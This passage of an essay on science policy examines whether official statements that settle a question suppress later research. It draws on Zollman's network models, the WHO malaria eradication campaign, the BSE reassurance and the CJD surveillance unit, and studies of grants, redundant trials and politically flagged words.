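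They mostly reran the 2007 version of the model, with at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The advantage disappeared when the better method succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny difference between the methods, the complete network found the better one in 99.12 per cent of simulations and the cycle found it in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the complete network would take less than two years and the cycle about 165.

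Zollman's settings make the researchers' task extremely hard. A method that succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time will produce fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 trials about 46 per cent of the time, so a whole round of work is little better than a coin toss at showing that the method succeeds more than half the time. The choice between 50 and 60 per cent in the worked example is much easier, and the report was wrong only because it had the weight of just 20 trials. With 1,000 trials, the chance that the 60 per cent method would produce fewer than 500 successes is less than one in a billion. An official statement based on plenty of data about a large effect is therefore unlikely to start the trap.

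Small health risks, however, can be nearly as hard to detect as the difference in Zollman's model, and a study like the 1926 investigation of leaded petrol is far too small to find them. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that some real communities may face such problems, but they argue that nobody knows which ones do, and that this should lower confidence in the effect. In every model they examined, communities needed a period of diversity to work well, which is consistent with Zollman's more general conclusion. But they thought it odd to respond to scarce data by sharing less of it. They preferred that some researchers keep exploring both options, or that everyone require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory.

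### The search for a real example

Radomski and colleagues, whose study of the ulcer literature removed the model's main historical example, argue that another will be hard to find. Scientists would have to have pursued the best available hypothesis and then dropped it, and they would have to have dropped it mainly because misleading results spread widely, not because of dogmatism or some other bias. Even the first condition is rarely met. When scientists reject a good hypothesis too early, some of them usually disagree, and the controversy keeps the hypothesis under consideration. A widely read mistake also has more readers who might spot it. Researchers in Zollman's model cannot spot mistakes, because they accept every result at face value.

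Leaded petrol is not a clear example either. Misleading accounts of the 1926 finding spread widely, but the industry's control over later research explains more of the delay.

Laboratory experiments give the model some indirect support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews several in which volunteers searched for good solutions while seeing some of their teammates' attempts. Showing them fewer attempts sometimes improved the group's performance, because members tried more varied solutions. In one experiment, by Derex and Boyd, teams of six built on earlier discoveries to develop technologies. Teams whose members saw every discovery failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, cite an experiment by Mason and Watts in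 which sparse groups generally did worse. The volunteers in these experiments were choosing among many possible solutions, not between two methods. Zollman also acknowledges that many predictions about large groups remain untested.

### What the model assumes

The argument that closure statements prolong errors assumes that a statement lowers the reward researchers can expect from studying a question, and that researchers, funders and journals respond to this. Zollman's model provides no evidence for either assumption. His researchers always choose the method that looks most likely to succeed because he programmed them to, and the worked example assumes that they treat an official report as data. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds policy makers to a similar model, but they listen to scientists without influencing them.

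Researchers may behave differently if they compete for the credit for a discovery, as they do in models by Philip Kitcher and by Strevens that Wu and O'Connor cite. An unpopular project can then be attractive because it has fewer rivals. If this incentive is strong enough, some researchers will keep testing a possibility that an official body has dismissed.

The model does support the argument's other two premises, that little new evidence then appears and that errors last longer. If researchers stop using a method, an error about it can last indefinitely. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only people who use the method can learn about it.

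*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates sixteen researchers choosing between two historical theories of burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning solid releases a substance and should lose mass. According to the oxygen theory, it takes up oxygen and should gain mass. All sixteen researchers measure the mass in every round, whichever theory they prefer. The measurements show a loss for 80 rounds and then a gain. The researchers switch to the oxygen theory after a delay, once the new measurements outweigh the old ones.

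In another simulation, half the researchers measured only how much gas the burning solid absorbed, which could not distinguish the theories, and the other half measured only the solid's mass. When the two groups shared their predictions but not how strongly they favoured each theory, the gas group came to favour phlogiston and the mass group oxygen. When they shared their preferences too, both groups chose oxygen. Sharing preferences helped here because the mass group kept collecting the decisive evidence, whereas in Zollman's model researchers stop collecting it once they all agree.

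### Paying for minority research

A community can escape Zollman's trap if a few of its members keep testing the option that looks worse. Those members will probably fail, while everyone benefits from what they learn, so, as Zollman notes, individuals may explore too little if left to themselves. To make up the difference, Wu and O'Connor propose that funding bodies spend most of their money on the most promising theories and regularly set aside smaller amounts for less promising ones. This imitates a standard solution to the bandit problem, in which the gambler usually plays the machine that looks better but occasionally tries the other.

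In the worked example, suppose the field runs 1,000 trials a year, and after the official report a funder reserves 50 of them for the doubtful method. If the method succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, as the report implied, the field loses about five of its 500 expected successes. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the reserved trials will probably revive the method, and switching to it will add about 100 successes a year. If we count only the year of the test and the year after, reserving the trials is worthwhile when the chance that the report is wrong is more than about one in twelve. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still put that chance at about one in six after reading the report.

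In medicine, though, the five lost successes could mean five fewer patients treated successfully. Under research ethics, doctors can generally enrol patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Wu and O'Connor suggest that where experts disagree, funders can support different teams to test the treatments each team believes in. Where hardly any expert favours a treatment, testing it may be unethical even if it would be informative.

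Laboratories also cannot change direction every year, because equipment and training tie them to particular kinds of work. Wu and O'Connor therefore recommend long-term grants for some laboratories that study unpopular theories, and extra compensation for their researchers, who are less likely to make a discovery that earns them credit. If reviewers cannot agree which unpopular theories deserve the money, a funder could reject clearly weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. A weighted lottery would give the favoured approaches better odds without excluding the others.

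Zollman suggests that scientists communicate less, but Wu and O'Connor reject this except for short periods. The teams that produced the first image of a black hole, for example, worked separately on the same data before comparing their pictures. This kept one team's mistakes from influencing the others, and nobody had to ignore useful results for long.

Public funders control only part of research. Businesses pay for 72 per cent of research and development in the United States, and they may have no interest in testing an option that threatens their products. Wu and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to share their findings, perhaps after a period of exclusive use to preserve their incentive to do the research. Such a rule would have made more of the leaded petrol industry's data public, but it would not have required the industry to study children.

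Reserving funds for minority research can also help those who manufacture doubt. Tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease, and a company can also support honest scientists whose methods produce results that suit it. Some solutions to the bandit problem reduce exploration as evidence accumulates, and a funder could do the same. Wu and O'Connor see no reason to encourage more disagreement about whether humans are warming the climate, and suggest that funders should spend less on fringe research in some settled fields.

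## Keeping watch after the announcement: malaria and BSE

Unlike the researchers in Zollman's model, a health service that counts cases of a disease may discover that an official position is wrong even if nobody is studying the question. Whether it does depends on what data collection and research continue after the announcement.

In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria, confident that the insecticide DDT would work almost everywhere. In 1989 the British government told the public that BSE, a new brain disease of cattle, was most unlikely to affect people. Both judgments were wrong. Malaria research shrank during the WHO programme, and when the disease returned there were too few specialists to deal with it. The British government kept funding BSE research and set up a unit to watch for human cases. Within seven years of the reassurance, the unit had found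 a new human disease.

### Why DDT seemed to be enough

Malaria is caused by a parasite that *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that experts had long disagreed about whether to fight it with large campaigns against mosquitoes or by having each district gradually improve its drainage and medical care. In the 1930s health workers had to spray pyrethrum indoors every week to kill mosquitoes. DDT stayed on a wall for six months or a year, which made it practical to treat whole rural regions.

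George Macdonald's mathematical model showed why killing adult mosquitoes should work so well. A mosquito that bites an infected person cannot pass the parasite on until the parasite has developed inside it, which takes roughly ten days. In the model, transmission is proportional to m × a² × pⁿ ÷ (−ln p), where m is the number of mosquitoes per person, a is the number of times each mosquito bites people per day, p is its chance of surviving a day, and n is the number of days the parasite needs to develop.

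Halving the number of mosquitoes halves transmission, but shortening their lives can reduce it much more. If spraying lowers a mosquito's daily chance of survival from 90 to 70 per cent, the share that live for ten days falls from about 35 to 3 per cent, and the survivors have fewer days left to bite. Together these effects cut transmission about fortyfold.

The calculation applies only if the mosquitoes rest on sprayed walls, and there was already evidence that many did not. Jeffery's presidential address to the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene, *Malaria Control in the Twentieth Century* (1976), cites a review of 100 reports from before DDT, covering 33 species, most of which sometimes spent the day outdoors. In 1949 Smith and Dy tested DDT in the Philippines and concluded that spraying houses there did not control malaria effectively, but the country later sprayed widely.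 According to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, the planners of the world programme based its logistics on a campaign in Greece. Yet Foy and his colleagues had suggested in 1948 that malaria in Greece was falling just as much in unsprayed areas.

Greece was also a reason to hurry, because mosquitoes there had shown resistance to DDT in 1951 and supporters of eradication wanted to finish before the insecticide stopped working. Critics doubted that a campaign could succeed in countries with poor roads and few health services. They also warned that people protected for a few years would lose their immunity and be in more danger if spraying then lapsed. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the programme in 1955 by an overwhelming majority.

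An expert committee drew up the plan the following year. Teams would spray every house in an "attack phase" of several years, then stop spraying and track down the remaining cases in a "consolidation phase". Nájera and colleagues write that the campaign was based on the assumption that all the necessary knowledge was available and further research was superfluous. A regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told its board that "now we know exactly" the schedule of an eradication campaign. These were closure statements of the "remedy is known" kind. The one large exception was tropical Africa, where almost everyone admitted that nobody knew how to eradicate malaria.

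### What happened to malaria research

WHO's plan left little room for specialists who wanted to adapt it. Experienced malariologists had worked in the field, finding out why malaria persisted in particular places. The programme's leaders considered this experience unnecessary, and even harmful if it led to local changes to the plan, so they preferred to hire young people and train them at new Malaria Eradication Training Centres. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods. Countries abandoned older measures such as draining marshes, and at first the programme treated even antimalarial drugs as redundant.

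Jeffery, who worked at the US Center for Disease Control, explained why malaria research lost its funding. Legislators were paying millions for eradication on the virtual promise that malaria would be extinct in five to ten years, so they could not be expected to fund basic research too. Able young scientists had little reason to build a career on a disappearing disease. "We have lost a generation of malariologists and a generation of malaria research," he said. The US National Malaria Society had already merged with another society in 1951, after malaria had nearly disappeared from the country. Jeffery called the merger "perhaps premature".

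Those who objected met hostility. Jeffery recalled that some circles considered it "sacrilege" to suggest that mosquito behaviour needed more study or that, even after years of failure in a country, eradication might not be feasible there. Supporters of the programme hinted that critics only wanted to protect their careers. Critics could still speak from prominent positions, however, and Clay Huff used his own presidential address to the same society in 1964 to warn that the programme had greatly depleted support for research and training.

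### Sri Lanka's return from 17 cases

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was one of the programme's showpieces, and WHO sent malariologists there to train. It recorded only 17 cases of malaria in 1963 and soon stopped spraying. By 1967 it was recording about 3,500 cases a year. An epidemic followed, with more than 1.5 million reported cases between 1968 and 1970, by Jeffery's count.

The country had a surveillance system, but Nájera and colleagues write that it failed to react to four years of clear deterioration, and that officials also ignored 30 years of knowledge about how often epidemics struck the island. The rate of growth was a warning, even if a few hundred cases in a population of more than ten million may have looked unimportant.

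WHO's expert committee had given managers more guidance on when to stop spraying than on what to do if malaria came back. It first suggested stopping when there was less than one new infection a year for every 2,000 people, and later changed this to one for every 10,000. The committee wanted managers to use these figures alongside local judgement, but many treated them as sufficient on their own. Sri Lanka also needed a threshold above which it had to start spraying again.

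The epidemic helped change WHO's policy. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that eradication was not feasible everywhere in the short term and that controlling malaria was a respectable aim in the meantime. The programme had still protected millions of people, and WHO certified 21 countries or territories as free of malaria by the mid-1970s, although in many of them the disease had been rare or declining before the programme began. *A sticky situation* attributes most of the disease's retreat since 1900 either to the programme or to other changes during the same years, such as economic development.

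### How much of the decline came from confidence?

Jeffery blamed the programme's confidence for the loss of research. A later WHO review, quoted by the news service Aceprensa, said instead that falling short of eradication led to "a sense of defeat" and to the abandonment of research. Research should have shrunk soon after 1955 if confidence was the cause, but after the programme failed in the late 1960s if defeat was.

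The available dates suggest that confidence caused the first decline in research. Huff described the loss of research in 1964, five years before the Assembly changed course. The malaria researcher Ian McGregor, whom Nájera and colleagues quote, wrote that support for research "contracted swiftly" and that it took "10 years and a war" to halt the trend. The war was in Vietnam, where drug-resistant malaria led the US Army to start a large research programme in the second half of the 1960s. By then, WHO had also begun to support some new research as it recognised the campaign's problems. The decline was already beginning to reverse before defeat was acknowledged in 1969, so the defeat cannot have caused it.

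This evidence has weaknesses. Huff, McGregor and Jeffery all belonged to the field that lost money, and Jeffery gives no yearly figures for research spending during the campaign. Spending would probably have fallen somewhat whatever WHO said, because malaria had disappeared from the United States by 1951 and American voters had less reason to pay for research on it.

The evidence on training is stronger, because WHO openly chose to replace experienced field scientists with people it had trained to carry out a standard plan. WHO went wrong in the malaria programme by assuming that it already knew enough. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* gives examples from other eradication campaigns of research that helped to eradicate smallpox, nearly eradicate polio and eliminate measles from the Americas.

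Confidence explains much less of what happened after 1969. *The Global Health System* describes a decline in interest and funding for both research and control, and puts foreign aid for malaria control at less than $20 million a year from 1975 to 1994. UNICEF and other agencies moved their money to general health programmes, and the oil crisis raised the price of insecticide. The programme's budget had already been in trouble for years. The United States, which had supplied more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria account, stopped contributing in 1963.

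The lost research mattered because surveillance can detect a resurgence of disease but cannot provide new ways to control it. By 1975 India expected at least 4 to 5 million malaria cases a year, up from a few hundred thousand in the late 1960s. The resurgence was obvious, but Jeffery wrote that 20 years of limited research had produced no significant new means of controlling malaria.

### BSE: a reassurance and a warning

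British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE, in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle and is always fatal. The animals caught it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in July 1988. By then people had been eating beef from infected herds for several years.

In April 1988 ministers asked a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on the risks. In its report, published on 27 February 1989, the working party called the risk to people remote and said BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. In the next sentence it warned that if this assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". It added that complete reassurance might have to wait a decade or more, because diseases of this type take so long to produce symptoms.

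The working party relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. Scrapie had been present in Britain for over 200 years, and nobody had found that it spread to people. This was fairly good evidence about scrapie, but it applied to BSE only if the two diseases behaved alike, which the working party had no direct way to check. The absence of human cases in 1989 was also very weak evidence of safety, since anyone infected earlier in the decade would probably still have felt well.

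Ministers gradually dropped the warning from their statements. Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that the junior agriculture minister Donald Thompson told MPs on 16 February, shortly after receiving the report, that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". On the day of publication, his colleague Baroness Trumpington gave the House of Lords a fuller account that included the warning, but Hansard records her describing the possible implications as "serious" instead of "extremely serious". Later in the statement she called the risk "very remote".

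On 4 April the MP Ron Davies asked about the danger of eating cattle that were infected but did not yet look ill. The question mattered because farmers were sending such animals to slaughter as healthy. Thompson's whole answer, in Hansard, was that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, according to the Southwood report. The warning had dropped out within five weeks, much as the US committee's caveat about leaded petrol did in 1926.

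Concern about cost may have influenced the report itself. Southwood later told a public inquiry that Sir Derek Andrews, the agriculture ministry's top civil servant, had hoped the report's recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), and said there was no record of anything that could be read that way.

### The unit that found the human disease

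The government kept investigating BSE despite its own reassurance. In her statement, Trumpington listed a study of whether cattle could infect one another, work on how much heat the infectious agent could survive, and a new committee under the virologist David Tyrrell to set research priorities. She put research spending for 1988–89 at almost £1 million. She also said the Chief Medical Officer would make sure doctors could detect any change in the pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human brain disease that resembles BSE.

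This promise led to the CJD Surveillance Unit, which was set up in Edinburgh in May 1990 and led by the neurologist Robert Will. Doctors across the country referred suspected cases to it. The unit's staff examined patients, interviewed their families about diet, work and medical history, and studied brain tissue after death.

By March 1996 the unit had identified ten patients with a form of CJD that nobody had described before. Ordinary CJD mostly kills people in their sixties, usually within months. These patients had all fallen ill before age 42, their illness lasted longer, and their brains contained unusual deposits of protein. On 20 March the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. Experiments on mice soon confirmed that the same infectious agent caused both diseases. The new form, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people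 in the UK.

A count of deaths alone would probably have missed the first cases. Ordinary CJD was killing about 30 to 50 people a year in the UK. If the average was 40, chance would commonly move the yearly figure by about six in either direction, and ten extra cases over two years would add only five a year. The unit noticed them because it recorded patients' ages and symptoms and examined their brains.

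But watching for human cases could not protect people who were already infected. Variant CJD typically takes ten years or more to appear, so most of its victims had probably caught it before the unit opened. Earlier evidence came from animals. In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat in Bristol had died of a similar brain disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the case weakened the comparison that Southwood's reassurance depended on. In response, the Chief Medical Officer announced that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

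### The Phillips inquiry

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent an overreaction that they campaigned to reassure the public, which the inquiry called a mistake. They had repeatedly cited the Southwood report, a provisional opinion, as if it were a scientific certainty. When Dorrell made his announcement, the public felt betrayed.

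The inquiry also described delays in research, some of which began before any official reassurance. During the first half of 1987, the government's veterinary laboratory restricted information about the new disease, which made it harder to gather data on how far it had spread. Officials assumed for years that an animal would have to eat a substantial amount of infected material to catch BSE, so they worried too little about traces of banned material getting into cattle feed at the mills. An experiment that began only in 1992 showed that one gram of infected brain was enough. More than 40,000 cattle born after the feed ban developed the disease.

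Southwood made a similar complaint about the agriculture ministry in *'Too secret...too late'*, criticising it for too much secrecy, a late start, "too much anxiety to keep research in-house" and over-optimistic readings of scientific advice. But he wrote that nobody may ever know whether even one death resulted from the failure to apply the safety rules rigorously after 1989.

The BSE reassurance did not stop research, and the CJD unit worked as intended. But the reassurance seems to have made ministers slow to change their position when evidence such as the Bristol cat appeared. A surveillance unit can report its findings, but someone has to decide in advance which findings would matter.

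### Reopening conditions

A reopening condition is a finding, named in advance, that would put a closed question back under study. The 1989 Southwood report could have included one such as "if BSE infects a species that does not catch scrapie, the government will ask for a new assessment of the risk to people". The 1990 case in a cat would have met this condition. Ministers could then no longer have relied on the report without asking for a new assessment, even though the case did not prove that people were in danger.

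Agreeing in advance on what finding would reopen the question matters because people who have defended a position can usually find a reason to discount new evidence against it. The agreement also protects a correct statement, because if critics demand a new inquiry after every alarming story, the body that issued the statement can point out that nothing has met the agreed condition.

To make such a condition work, a closure statement needs to specify five things:

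- Its scope, meaning which harm it rules out, for whom and over what period. A finding about adult drivers or about scrapie should not reassure people about children or BSE.
- The data that somebody will collect. These have to be capable of revealing the harm, as the CJD unit's brain examinations were and a count of deaths was not.
- Who will pay, and for how long. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol recommended more research but had no money for it, and WHO's special malaria account depended on a single donor.
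- Who may see the data. If only the body that made the statement can see them, it can overlook or explain away its own mistake.
- A date for reviewing the statement even if nothing has gone wrong. For a disease that takes ten years to appear, a review after two years would show almost nothing.

Sri Lanka had the data but no rule requiring anyone to act on them. A workable rule might have been "if cases double two years running, spraying resumes in the affected districts". Teams would sometimes have sprayed unnecessarily under this rule, since a rise from 17 cases to 34 doesn't always mean that malaria is returning. A country could reduce this problem by also setting a minimum number of cases.

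### When surveillance is worth the cost

Surveillance can be worthwhile even if an official statement is probably right, though a body confident in its statement may see it as a waste of money. Suppose that surveillance costs 2 units a year for 30 years, or 60 units in all, and that undetected harm amounts to 100 units a year if the statement is wrong. Discovering the mistake would take 30 years without surveillance and 6 years with it. Surveillance would therefore prevent 24 years of harm, or 2,400 units, but only if the statement is wrong.

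If p is the probability that the statement is wrong, the expected benefit of surveillance is 2,400p, which exceeds the cost of 60 when p is greater than 60/2,400, or 2.5 per cent. A panel that describes a harm as "most unlikely" could easily mean a chance of 2.5 per cent or more, so it can believe its statement and still recommend surveillance.

The calculation assumes that somebody acts as soon as surveillance reveals the harm, and that acting stops the harm completely. But Sri Lanka's officials did not act for four years, and nobody could cure people who had already caught variant CJD. If action prevents only half of the 2,400 units, the break-even probability doubles to 5 per cent.

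False alarms would also raise the break-even probability, to about 4 per cent if surveillance of a harmless product is expected to cause 40 units' worth of needless bans and worry over the 30 years. The calculation also treats a cost in 30 years' time as equal to the same cost today. Discounting future costs and benefits by 5 per cent a year would, on its own, raise the break-even probability to about 3 per cent, because the body pays for surveillance from the start and the benefit comes later.

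The calculation also omits factors that would strengthen the case for surveillance. It holds the harm at 100 units a year, but an infection can multiply, as malaria did in Sri Lanka. It also ignores what researchers learn from the data about how to treat or prevent the harm once they find it.

The chance of error, p, is the hardest number to estimate. The body that issued the statement usually makes the estimate, and WHO's planners in 1956 would probably have given a low figure. They could have asked the malariologists they were replacing for a second estimate.

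## What has been measured: grants, papers and dissent

Each history so far follows a single question, so none can show what usually happens to research after an official statement. The most direct attempt to measure this is *Impact of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program* (Portnoy, Miller and colleagues, 2007), which examined six NIH consensus conferences held between 1998 and 2001. Research did not shrink on any of the six topics.

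### Research before and after six conferences

For each topic, Portnoy and colleagues searched NIH's databases for the three years before and the three years after the conference. They counted grants for projects scientists proposed themselves, together with NIH's own announcements inviting research on the topic. The total rose for five topics and stayed the same for the sixth.

The team also asked staff at the sponsoring institutes which activities had resulted from the conferences. By this narrower count, only two of the six topics gained. Staff may have overlooked some activities, and the team wanted fuller participation from the institutes in any future study.

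Without comparison topics, nobody can tell how much of the growth would have happened anyway. NIH's budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003. For a conference held in 1998 or 2001, NIH had over 40 per cent more to spend in the three years afterwards than in the three years before. A topic could therefore have gained even without a conference, although grants also got larger and their number grew more slowly than the budget. The institutes also helped choose the topics, and an institute that already plans to spend more on a disease has a good reason to hold a conference about it.

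The count is still evidence against the view that official statements always suppress research. If they did, research on all six topics should have shrunk, or at least stayed flat while NIH's spending grew. The count could miss a weaker effect, however, because research on a topic can grow after a statement but more slowly than it would have without one.

These statements were also unusually favourable to research. NIH panels normally listed the questions that still needed study, as the 1984 cholesterol panel and the 1994 ulcer panel did. In 1998, a panel on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder reported that knowledge of the disorder's causes was still largely speculative, which reads like an invitation to study them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a statement such as the Federal Trade Commission's in 1936, when it called leaded petrol "entirely safe" and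 listed nothing left to study.

Some conferences exist only to encourage research. Since 2000 the journal *Academic Emergency Medicine* has held one every year to agree on a research agenda for a chosen topic. Nishijima, Dinh and colleagues (2014) traced the 852 people who wrote papers for the first eleven in *Quantifying Federal Funding and Scholarly Output*. Of these, 137 later won US federal funding for 318 projects. A conference cost $60,000 to $100,000, and the median one led to 22 projects on its own topic, worth about $20 million.

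The comparison of cost and funding is biased in the conferences' favour. Nishijima and colleagues did not count the funding that the same people had won before the conferences, and organisers tend to invite researchers who are already good at winning grants. The society behind the journal was also questioning whether to keep paying for the conferences, and two of the team edited the journal. The team acknowledged that they could not show that the conferences had led to the funding.

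### When an eminent scientist dies

Researchers may avoid a question because a powerful figure has taken a position on it, even if no official body has. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measured this kind of influence by examining what happened after 452 leading life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The timing of a death, particularly a sudden one, has little to do with how promising a field is, so a change immediately afterwards probably results from the death.

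The team defined each scientist's subfields from the content of papers, using PubMed's software for finding related articles. When the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz died in 2003, for instance, one of his subfields consisted of the 72 articles most closely related to a paper he had published in 1998. This method produced 3,076 subfields in which a star had died. For comparison, the team found 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive, matched on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. Publication had followed similar trends in both groups before the deaths. The table shows how far the subfields whose star had died then diverged from the others, excluding the star's own papers.

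| Who did the work | Change in papers | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| The star's former co-authors | −21% | −23% |
| Everyone else | +9% | +12% |
| Total | +5%, within the range of chance | +5%, within the range of chance |

Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere and seldom cited the star. The number of their papers that reached the top 1 per cent for citations rose by 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

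The stars had apparently not blocked these outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH's grant review panels and only three edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost the most prominent stars, which suggests that outsiders had stayed away because they expected a poor reception. Among those subfields, there was no increase where the star's co-authors sat on review panels. That comparison is less reliable than the main result, because such subfields may differ from the rest in other ways.

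This supports one part of the argument about closure statements, that researchers respond to authority without being ordered to. It also suggests that counting papers can miss the effect, because the subfields were about as busy before the stars died as afterwards, but different people were doing the work. The newcomers did not publish more overall but moved from other subjects, which presumably received less of their attention as a result.

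The comparison between an eminent scientist and an official statement is limited, because the scientist draws students and collaborators into a subject, while a statement that the subject is settled gives them a reason to leave. The newcomers also generally did not overturn what the eminent scientist had believed, so the deaths do not show that authority had been protecting errors.

### Trials that continue after the answer

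Medical researchers sometimes go on testing a treatment long after the evidence is conclusive. The standard example is aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Between 1987 and 2002, researchers published 64 randomised trials of whether it reduced the need for blood transfusions. A cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in order of publication and recalculates the combined result after each one, shows that the result had settled by the twelfth trial, in June 1992. Aprotinin cut the odds of needing a transfusion by three-quarters. If 60 per cent of patients would need one without the drug, about 27 per cent would need one with it.

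Another 52 trials followed. The researchers seem not to have known of the earlier work, or not to have used it. According to *Aprotinin*, an article on the medical research website Testing Treatments, the share of relevant earlier trials that each new report cited fell from a high of 33 per cent to 10 per cent. None of the reports cited the systematic reviews published in 1994 and 1997.

But the trials had answered only the question about transfusions. In 2008 a large Canadian trial found that patients on aprotinin were about 50 per cent more likely to die than patients on two alternative drugs. Earlier meta-analyses had not found this increase. The typical aprotinin trial had only 64 patients, and if about 5 per cent of them died, it would have recorded three deaths. A funder who declared aprotinin fully understood in 1992 would have prevented much waste, but might also have prevented the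 trial that found the higher death rate.

Official guidelines do not always stop researchers from repeating trials either. Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, searched for trials that compared four routine treatments for a severe type of heart attack with a placebo or no treatment. They called a trial redundant if it was still recruiting patients a year after national guidelines had firmly recommended the treatment. Of 983 trials in mainland China, 775 were redundant, and 631 of those began after that cutoff. The Chinese guidelines dated from 2007 and 2010, but the number of redundant trials peaked in 2016. Jia and colleagues estimate that 1,091 patients in the control groups died because they did not receive a proven treatment.

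None of the five American trials was redundant, but this does not show that American researchers follow guidelines, because all five appeared before 1995 and the relevant American guidelines came out in 2004 and 2008. American researchers had stopped running such trials well before the guidelines existed, presumably because the evidence had persuaded them or their ethics committees.

If published trials count as evidence, the Chinese trials are a clear exception to the idea that little new evidence appears after a closure statement. But they would have been poor at exposing a mistake. In almost all of those that reported heart complications, patients and doctors knew who was getting the treatment. All 775 trials concluded that the treatment worked, and the next Chinese guideline, in 2019, cited none of them.

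Repeating a trial is not always wasteful, because earlier trials might have been biased, or their results might have been due to chance or might not apply to other kinds of patient. In *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, Ker and Roberts looked at 126 trials of another drug and asked whether researchers had such reasons to continue.

### Flagged words and cancelled grants

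The best recent evidence on how researchers react to officials comes from political pressure in the United States. In early 2025 newspapers reported that federal agencies were screening research documents for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The lists made some subjects less rewarding to study, and researchers should respond to that if the argument about closure statements is right. The lists were not closure statements themselves, because nobody claimed that evidence had settled the questions these words referred to.

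In *Science under Threat?* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer tested this on 28,081 economics working papers, which economists release before journals review them. After the lists appeared, the share of papers using a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points at universities that depend heavily on federal research money, relative to universities that depend on it less. This fall is substantial, because only about 11 per cent of all the papers used a listed word in this way.

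Lost grants explain little of the gap. Only 18 per cent of the American papers acknowledged any federal funding, and the estimate barely changed when the team excluded those papers. Rohner and colleagues conclude that economists were probably censoring themselves. But the result is not very secure. If the lists had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. When the team classified economists by their own university instead of their co-authors' universities, the gap shrank to 1.2 points and could easily have been chance.

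Some authors may have changed only their vocabulary. About half of the estimated fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, but an author who studied the same question without using the listed words would also drop out of this count. This problem is greatest for environmental research, because only a quarter of papers on the subject used a listed word even before 2025.

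*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) is consistent with the economics study. It reports that American scientists exposed to international tensions moved away from their usual topics more than other scientists did, and often before they had received any new grant. Funding also matters. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how the National Science Foundation, which funds much American computing research, abruptly withdrew two grants for GenderMag, a method of finding gender bias in software, weeks after approving the project's latest annual report. The number of papers on diversity in software engineering had been rising for years and then suddenly fell. There was no comparison subject, so other causes may have contributed to the fall.

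In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control", and the agency largely stopped funding research on gun injuries. The Huffington Post reported a count in which publications on gun violence fell by 64 per cent between 1998 and 2012. In another count, the yearly number levelled off over the same period. The two may differ because a steady number of papers is a shrinking share of a growing literature. Congress began funding the research again in 2020, and the number of published studies has since increased, according to HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* (2024).

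*Governance by Evidence* (2025) tracked how often published prediction models used variables that new regulations covered. It found no detectable change in use when the regulations came in, although the data could not rule out a fall of 10 per cent or a rise of 25 per cent.

There is much less evidence about people who openly disagree. Rohner and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 4 per cent of American academics reported being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over their research, talks or other publications. That figure covers all controversies, not just disagreement with official bodies, and leaves out anyone who avoided trouble by keeping quiet.

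### A study that would answer the question

A better study would start with many dated statements from one body, some of which close a question while others leave it open. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises family doctors on screening and other preventive care, issues such statements. *A Primer on Repeated Sitting Exposure and the Cardiovascular System* explains that the Task Force's grades run from A, a strong recommendation, to D, a recommendation against, and that a separate I grade means the evidence is insufficient. If closure itself discourages research, research should fall after an A or a D but not after an I. These grades concern remedies, so researchers would need a second set of statements, perhaps from drug or chemical regulators, to study declarations of safety.

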